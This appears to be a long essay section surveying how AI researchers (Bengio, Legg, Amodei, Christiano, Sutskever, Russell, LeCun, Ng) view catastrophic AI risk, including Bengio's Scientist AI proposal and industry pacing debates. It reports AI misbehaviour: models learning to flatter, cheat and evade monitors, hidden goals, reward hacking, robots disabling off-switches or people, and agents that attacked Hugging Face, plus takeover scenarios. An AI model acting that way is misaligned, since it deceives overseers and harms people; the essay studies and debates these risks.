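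The reasons Bengio emphasizes have also changed. Soon after he signed the pause letter, his *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* gave "an unexpected acceleration" as the reason. *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, quotes him as saying that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. In autumn 2023 he told Obsolete that the reasoning was like "one plus one equals two", since nobody knew how to make such systems safe and they might arrive in five years. A year later he told Turner that thinking about his children had made him decide to act. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that reason alone is weak for most people, and that he had needed love for his children to counter the unconscious drive to look the other way.

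He may have come to understand himself better, or settled on the version that moves listeners most. Some of the difference comes from the audience, since he again gave speed as the reason in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a 2025 talk on his technical work.

The new evidence and the shorter timeline that followed from it must have prompted Bengio to act, because they were what changed in the winter of 2022–23. He had known the argument since 2019, so it was not enough alone. Love for his family was not enough either, since he was already a father and the grandchild he mentions in the essay, then 20 months old, was born about a year before ChatGPT came out.

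Shorter timelines alone would probably not have moved Bengio to act. In his statement to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he said that recent progress had led all three Turing laureates to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. If so, LeCun also shortened his timeline, but he did not become alarmed. A near date is frightening only to someone who already thinks that control is an unsolved problem. Even then, a person may do nothing about it. I. J. Good expected the ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and kept proposing ways to build it.

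Feeling may explain why Bengio went further than Good, though its role is the hardest part of his account to check, since nobody can know what he would have done without it. He told Wiblin that for a while he hoped somebody would have a reassuring answer, and that he talked to people who thought it would all be fine. They didn't convince him, but his search for reassurance counts against the suspicion that he wanted to be frightened.

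### From testimony to a laboratory

In November 2023 the British government commissioned him to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Turner says that 30 nations, the European Union and the United Nations backed its advisory panel. The report was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which, Bengio told Obsolete, summarises existing science for governments and does no research of its own. The January 2025 edition had 96 expert contributors and made no policy recommendations. It recorded that some experts find loss of control over AI implausible and others think it likely. Bengio therefore had to give a fair account of the view that it is implausible, which he was arguing against elsewhere.

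In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars, about $216 million, in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*.

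### A predictor without goals

LawZero's project follows from Bengio's account of what is wrong with current training. In a post of September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argues that both stages of training give models goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals, such as staying alive. Reinforcement learning, in which developers strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward, then makes them better at getting approval, which flattery and unnoticed cheating also earn. Companies add monitors to catch bad behaviour. In CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compares this to rewarding drivers for arriving early and putting speed detectors on the road, which leads drivers to learn where the detectors are.

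Bengio's alternative is a system he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true and have no stake in the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The first step is to label the training data, separating observed facts, such as measurements and proofs, from communication acts, which are records that somebody said something. "The Earth is flat" then enters the data as "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", and the system has to explain why the person wrote it. The candidate explanations must always include that the claim is true, but a false belief may explain the evidence better.

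The predictor learns from all this to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfectly consistent reasoner would give a statement after starting from some prior beliefs and taking in all the data. The other essential rule is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. Training a weather model on past records gives it no reason to prefer sunshine, and Bengio wants a system that can answer questions about anything to have no preference about outcomes either.

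Such a predictor could first serve as a guardrail. Before an ordinary AI agent acts, software would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause a given harm, and would block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio admits to Wiblin that the world wants agents and that he used to explain this part badly. He now thinks developers can build an agent from the predictor by using it to identify actions that would probably achieve a goal safely, and that similar guarantees would hold. The July 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents outside its scope.

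### The doubt about hidden goals

A system trained only to predict might still develop goals of its own. Predicting people well requires some internal model of how they plan and deceive, and training might produce a network that uses this model to pursue its own goals, answering almost every question honestly but distorting the few answers that matter. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), concedes that agency can emerge unexpectedly and that even a machine that only answers questions affects the world through its answers.

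Bengio replies that serious harm would need many false answers. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the risk of many separate actions, in a coordinated way, while its other answers stayed consistent. Each false answer makes it less accurate, which training penalises, and no part of training rewards the pattern as a whole. Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

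The possible predictors are grouped by training error, and each is counted as often as it would occur among randomly initialised networks. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The result depends on those two numbers, which the paper argues are small but does not measure. Measuring R would be very hard, because almost no untrained network predicts as well as a capable one. The argument that R is tiny relies on counting how many separate errors a harmful plan needs. But a single hidden goal could produce all of those errors at once, which would make them much less of a coincidence than the count suggests. The paper considers this possibility and says that a hidden optimiser of this kind would either show up in the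 reasoning the system has to state in words or lose accuracy by deceiving. It also acknowledges that a network may hold beliefs it cannot express in sentences, so the problem of getting a model to reveal what it represents as true is "not fully resolved".

Experiments could settle more of this than further proofs. LawZero plans to train small models by the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing models to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. The labelling step is unfinished, since the paper states what that step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

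### Whether a remedy makes the risk easier to face

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share that confidence. He told Wiblin that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work. He also said he had come to think that a dictatorship by people using AI was more likely than an accidental loss of control.

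Bengio faced the risk in 2023 without having a remedy, and he told Wiblin that deciding to act relieved his anxiety. A remedy may matter more to other researchers. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that American Republicans accepted climate science more readily when the proposed solution was the free market rather than government regulation. An AI researcher told that the only answer is to stop has a strong motive to doubt the problem. Bengio offers such researchers something to build with much the same tools they already use.

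Bengio's proposal also lets him see his work as useful again, a view the essay describes him losing. By his own reasoning, he should therefore distrust his confidence in the proposal, and so should anyone who judges it. His incentives have changed too. In 2023, his warning meant giving up part of his identity for little gain. He now leads LawZero, a laboratory whose funding depends on governments believing both that the danger is serious and that his approach might work. When he asks safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies, he adds that LawZero and groups like it lack time and "people like you".

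Bengio told CBS News in late 2026 that, since the Hugging Face attack, he thinks things could go wrong sooner than he had expected. He said LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals as a result.

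## Researchers who worried first and built anyway

Bengio now asks safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies, but Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano founded or joined such companies partly because they worried about loss of control. They had this worry years before most of their colleagues, so they cannot say, as Hinton and Bengio can, that they did not see the danger or did not take it in while they were building. They have needed an argument that building was still the right thing to do.

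### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on how to define and measure intelligence in machines. He and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × the reward the agent can expect there

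K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more in the score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. An agent with a high score is good at reaching almost any goal, whether or not it benefits people. Legg ended the thesis by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity.

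In 2010 Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The next year, in a written interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year of human-level AI, he answered maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

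When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board, and in 2025 it dropped its own published pledge not to build AI for weapons. Legg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that hiring people for safety work had been very hard in the early years. The first recruit would do it only part-time because he feared it would harm his career.

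### Amodei, Christiano and training from human feedback

Amodei began as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls joining the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medicine, and then facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". In 2016 he, Christiano and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Chivers calls influential in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). They imagined a cleaning robot and asked how it could go wrong. It might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits learned in an office into a factory where they are dangerous. Its owner also can't check every action. Amodei and his colleagues argued that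 such accidents could be taken seriously without extreme scenarios, which made the subject easier for engineers to accept. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were attempting something like the robot's switching off its camera.

A year later Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others tried a partial remedy, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and the robot then trains to score well with that network. Nobody knew how to write a rule for a backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The method also had a visible flaw. In one test, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

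OpenAI later used the method to turn its language models into ChatGPT, so a piece of safety research helped start the commercial race. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers had to solve this basic problem before they could work on harder ones, and that cruder methods would have given companies nearly as good a product. He may be right about the product, but the public reaction to ChatGPT brought in so much money and competition that even a few months' delay might have mattered.

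### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever only partly fits this group, because he was one of the two students who won the ImageNet competition with Hinton in 2012, before he was known for any warning. By 2019 he was telling a documentary maker that very capable AI might treat people the way people treat animals when building a highway, without hating them or asking their permission.

In July 2023 OpenAI put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge of a new team, Superalignment, with four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team studied the problem by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) they trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did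 better than the weaker model. On language tasks, with an adjustment that let it favour its own confident answers over the labels, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment also did not test a strong model that tries to mislead its supervisor, which is the hardest case.

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and three outside directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Within three days Sutskever had signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. His 2025 testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk suggests that the dispute was mostly about trust, though people often describe it as a fight over safety. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing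 Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. OpenAI's founders had given a non-profit board power over the company so that it could overrule commercial interests. When the board used that power, employees with shares to sell and a large investor got Altman reinstated in five days.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team less than a year into its four-year project. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to avoid the pressure to release products by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. That November he told Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people struggle to imagine systems they have not seen. That reasoning weakens the case for a company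 that develops AI out of public view.

### Stuart Russell, who stayed out

The 1995 first edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig has a section called "What if we do succeed?" Russell later came to think the field had no good answer. In 2016 he set up a research centre at Berkeley to look for one, and he has not built a rival to the companies' models.

He argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that try to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is. He and three colleagues worked out one consequence in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its owner. If it acts at once, the expected value is 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets the owner switch it off when the action is bad, the expected value is 5 (half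 of 10 plus half of 0). The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working. That reason disappears if the owner often judges wrongly, or if the robot becomes certain, even mistakenly, about what the owner wants.

Russell accepts that AI is dangerous but rejects the argument for building it anyway. His independence has limited his influence on how AI is built, since no leading company has based its main models on his design. Many of the people who went on to build AI learned from his textbook.

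### The argument for building

Amodei has defended the choice to build at greater length than the others. His argument needs three premises:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whatever the careful ones do.
2. Careful developers who work at the frontier, on the most capable systems, can make the technology safer.
3. Their presence does not speed up the race so much that it cancels the gain.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that abstaining from building AI would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technology follows money and regulation can change where the money is. This is a persuasive argument that governments could change AI's course, but a less persuasive one that any single researcher could. If Amodei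 had given up AI instead of starting Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI and Google would have carried on without him. Legg had less of an excuse in 2010, when hardly anyone was trying to build AGI. The claim that others will build it anyway also becomes truer each time somebody acts on it, since each new company gives the others more reason to make the same claim. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to control AGI, Amodei then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Sutskever later left it for Safe Superintelligence.

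For the second premise, Amodei relies mostly on example. In his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company publishes its safety methods for others to copy, and its practices attract good staff, which pushes rivals to match them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. This is his own account, but the mechanism is believable.

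Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligence built with current training methods to kill everyone, no matter who builds it or how careful they are. He tells Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that engineers train an AI system rather than write it, so they can't find a faulty line of code when it misbehaves. Amodei answers that he believes safe AI is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two disagree more about how hard alignment is than about whether to race.

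Commercial pressure is a danger even if alignment is fairly easy, because a careful company may not stay careful. OpenAI began with safety as part of its purpose, but Fortune (2026) found that the company changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and finally removed every reference to safety. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission. His best example is Mythos, a model he says the company held back from February to June 2026.

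The third premise is the weakest. Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic's racing leads other companies to race as well as to copy its safety work, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example to some extent without leading, which removes part of the reason to lead.

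Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to cheat or deceive in any significant way, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying today's models. On this view, speeding up AI development early did little harm, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Yet Amodei also says that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody has measured whether competition from Anthropic has brought that point forward, but if it has done so by a year, researchers have lost the kind of extra time he is now asking for.

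### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic at first tried to keep up with its rivals without leading the AI race. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It had trained its chatbot Claude by spring 2022 but kept it for research, releasing it only after rivals had narrowed the gap. Karpf now describes the company as winning the race.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises "if-then commitments" and compares them to a "minimum viable product" that a company releases early and keeps revising. He expected critics to attack the commitments for lacking rigour, but thought it better to adopt imperfect rules early than to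 wait decades for good ones. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company soon afterwards.

Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic dropped the pledge in its February 2026 revision. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and would instead publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. The change follows from the first premise, since a company that stops alone leaves the frontier to others who may be less careful. But it weakens the second. The pledge was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when stopping put it at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when a rival is close behind.

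In June Anthropic supported a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published the essay on 12 September 2026, days after one of his researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about extinction. In January, he had acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined. Now he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging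 Face had sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
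3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. The second step needs an exemption from American competition law. The third might include a speed limit on self-improving AI, which Amodei likened to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles.

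Other company heads mostly agreed. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too and saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but warned against leaving control to a few companies. Governments were less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins" and cites a charge in China's Global Times that the plan was meant to hold China back.

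Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can work among bankers because the law requires their presence and allows the bank to be punished. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people they sit beside will eventually apply for those people's jobs. The group of people involved is certainly small. METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, grew out of Christiano's research centre, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board. A legal requirement and public funding would address much of this objection.

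Infobae objected that Anthropic had offered to let others watch it but not to slow down alone. Amodei partly answered this on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next generation. Amodei also asked for a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and allowing regulators to block unsafe training. Anthropic therefore slowed down without waiting for rivals, though by weeks, and smaller research projects continued.

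The timing encouraged the accusation that warnings are marketing. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders can't verify the delay, and that the company had already disclosed it to investors as a business risk in October. The blog concedes that a false statement in that disclosure would carry legal risk, so there probably was some delay.

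Marketing can't explain why these people began to worry. Legg wrote his thesis two years before he co-founded a company, and Amodei was writing about accidents five years before he did. Marketing could explain when and how a company repeats the warning, and which rules it asks for. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his ambitions, and says every one of the proposals benefits Anthropic. That is a reason for others to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Advertising alone would also be an odd reason to ask for a law that let officials stop Anthropic's own training.

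### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. On 9 September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. This is a modest version of the second premise, since a board member can press for caution without building anything. It depends on the board being able to overrule the company, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points to warning signs that OpenAI's non-profit is not exercising independent oversight.

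He put numbers on his concern in that statement. In November he gave others in three Toronto lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), and in a podcast that *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes at length.

| When (2026) | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
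| September | The same within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| November, lectures | AI takeover | "something like a coin flip" | Developers build as quickly and easily as they can |
| November, lectures | AI takeover within three years | "high risk", no number | Realistic policy responses |
| November, podcast | Loss of control within one year | More like 10% than 1% | None stated |
| November, podcast | The same | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much |
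| November, podcast | Superintelligence within one year | About 1 in 3 | No slowing of current development |

He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, while people who want to stop them are as helpless as one person against the US military. He calls all such numbers subjective.

The coin flip describes a world in which nobody holds back, so it does not show that his estimate rose from 15 to 50 per cent. Even the one-year figures may have changed less than they seem to, because 4 per cent is proportionally closer to 10 than to 1 and so already counts as "more like 10". But he also said that two developments in the previous two months had greatly changed his view of how fast AI could advance: its performance in mathematics and computer science research, and evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.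 His estimate has therefore probably risen, though he has not said by how much.

Hinton, who hosts the lectures, called Christiano's message terrifying and said he would repeat it to a group of government leaders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer kills roughly one Canadian in four, so his remark implies a lifetime risk at least that high. This claim is bolder than either of his September figures, though it covers decades rather than three years.

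## Yann LeCun and other builders who reject the warning

The same autumn Christiano gave his Toronto lectures, Yann LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun also had "zero concerns" about the attack on Hugging Face. By then he had left Meta, after twelve years, to found AMI Labs in Paris.

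LeCun rejects Hinton and Bengio's conclusion for four reasons. He argues that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with aircraft. He also argues that alarm helps companies with closed models obtain regulation that harms everyone else. Any of the first three claims, if true, would make a takeover much less likely. The fourth concerns the warning's effects and could be true even if the warning is correct.

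### Language models as a dead end

Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative. One of his arguments compares amounts of data. A large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly 3 bytes each, which makes 60 terabytes of text. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures for a four-year-old, who has been awake for some 16,000 hours and whose eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second:

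16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds this to 100. A small child has therefore taken in more data than the model, mostly by watching the physical world. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what a child sees changes little from one second to the next. Children born blind also develop normal intelligence without this visual data.

In talks in 2023 LeCun gave another argument, about how a language model writes. It produces one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then:

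probability that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)^n

If each token had a 1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. Newer models often correct their own mistakes, and they can use other programs to check their work.

Instead, LeCun wants to build world models, which predict what will happen in the physical world. In the method AMI Labs uses, the system turns camera images into a compact description that omits unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf. It learns to predict how this description will change after an action. To decide what to do, it predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action whose result best meets its objective.

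The most impressive AI result of 2026 was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

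LeCun was unmoved, and in a post of 22 November he pointed out that there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). One reader replied that the teenager had 17 years of training first. That is true, but it is also LeCun's point, because people learn how the physical world works in those years.

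LeCun had already said in October that language models excel at mathematics and coding because the sequences there are predictable, so he was not making excuses after the fact (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* reports that he told Axios that spring that AI tools were still not very good at reasoning, which fits less well with the proof.

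Bengio had answered this premise two years earlier. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argues that an AI doesn't need every human ability to be dangerous. Matching the best people at AI research would be enough. One such system could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which could then improve AI in general and robotics too. Much of AI research is mathematics and coding, the two fields that LeCun exempts from his criticism. An AI that can't drive could therefore still help build one that can, though perhaps not in a sudden leap, because experiments take time and computing power.

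LeCun is also trying to build AI that has the missing ability. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that a new kind of AI would replace the current one within three to five years. If AMI Labs succeeds, his first premise will no longer be a reason for calm. The results of 2026 do not refute his claim about the physical world, but they make it much less reassuring.

### Intelligence without a wish to rule

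LeCun has long argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He says that humans got this drive from evolution and that machines would lack it. In 2023, according to AI Business, he told an interviewer that even among humans "the most dominating are definitely not the smartest".

Hinton and Bengio can agree with all of this, because their argument does not require AI to have a drive for dominance. Stuart Russell made the point in his 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun, using a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the reward is 1, there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can disable that person without losing any reward, then its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it doesn't. The robot will therefore disable the person, even though it gets no reward for having power.

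LeCun replied that only an incompetent designer would leave out a safeguard. He is right in this example, since any penalty above 0.01 for disabling people makes the robot leave them alone. Bengio explains in his essay why such a penalty may not work for a very capable system. Developers can't write down everything they consider unacceptable, so they give the machine an approximate description. This causes no problem if the machine can easily reach its goal within those limits. Otherwise, it will search for actions that satisfy the letter of the rule but not its purpose, as a company's lawyers do. Bengio adds that somebody could give an AI the goal of preserving itself, so it could have that goal without having evolved it.

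In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, LeCun called Hinton's idea of AI with maternal instincts a simplified version of what he had proposed for years, which was to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, but nobody has yet defined either precisely enough for a machine to follow. The proposal also applies to the systems LeCun hopes to build, while today's leading companies make language models, which lack this design. If those models become more capable than he expects, they will not have the safeguards they need.

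The Hugging Face attack bears on this premise. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. The agents showed no general desire for power, but nobody had asked them to break into another company. If the break-in counts as doing what they were asked, a system can do what it is asked and still cause serious harm, as Wiener feared in 1960.

### Safety by engineering

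LeCun told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also reports his view that AI advances gradually, in many fields, so an all-powerful machine can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and taught machine learning to millions of people online, also compares AI to aircraft. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he says people can't control aircraft perfectly but control them "pretty well" because engineers kept finding problems and fixing them.

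This is a good description of how most technology became safe. The process works when each failure is small enough to survive and investigators can find out what went wrong. Bengio doubts that AI will meet either condition. He writes that people may not get many chances to close the loopholes a superintelligent system finds. He also points out that engineers design how a network learns rather than what it does, so a hidden fault is hard to locate. Regulators also helped make aviation safe, since they can ground a type of aircraft until its maker fixes it. If the comparison holds, AI should have a regulator with similar powers.

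Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face. People stopped the agents and OpenAI tightened its security, as Ng would expect, and LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable". But LeCun also says that the test environments were "horribly designed" and that many AI laboratories do not understand basic cybersecurity. That opinion of the engineers is hard to reconcile with confidence that they will keep much more capable systems under control. No event so far has tested whether the method works on a machine smarter than the people correcting it.

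### Who gains from alarm

LeCun's fourth argument is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Meta released many of them while he worked there. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign, he told a US senator on social media that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating the senator. A year later he wrote that Amodei had hyped the dangers since 2019 so that open models "would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. He called this "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes that the history of the ban is more complicated, and quotes Amodei's statement of July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban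 on open-weights models".

Closed companies would certainly gain if governments restricted free competitors, but LeCun's explanations of the warning are hard to reconcile. He told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". According to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, he also called Amodei honest, and if Amodei honestly believes in the danger, he is not inventing it to outlaw his rivals.

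Bengio accepts that open models have so far probably done more good than harm, partly because they let university researchers study safety. But he objects that nobody can recall a model after releasing it, or repair a weakness that someone finds later. He compares publishing the weights of a human-level system to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and thinks elected governments rather than chief executives should set the limit on what can be released. Some hope that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones, but he replies that this depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and with biological weapons it may not be. The events of 2026 have not settled the dispute over open models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company that keeps its weights private, so doing that is not enough to prevent accidents.

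### Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan

Ng thinks that technology doesn't work in the way the warnings assume, an objection that doesn't depend on language models being a dead end. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that in September 2026 he called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science", while granting that cybersecurity and other risks are real. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng told a US Senate forum the same in 2023.

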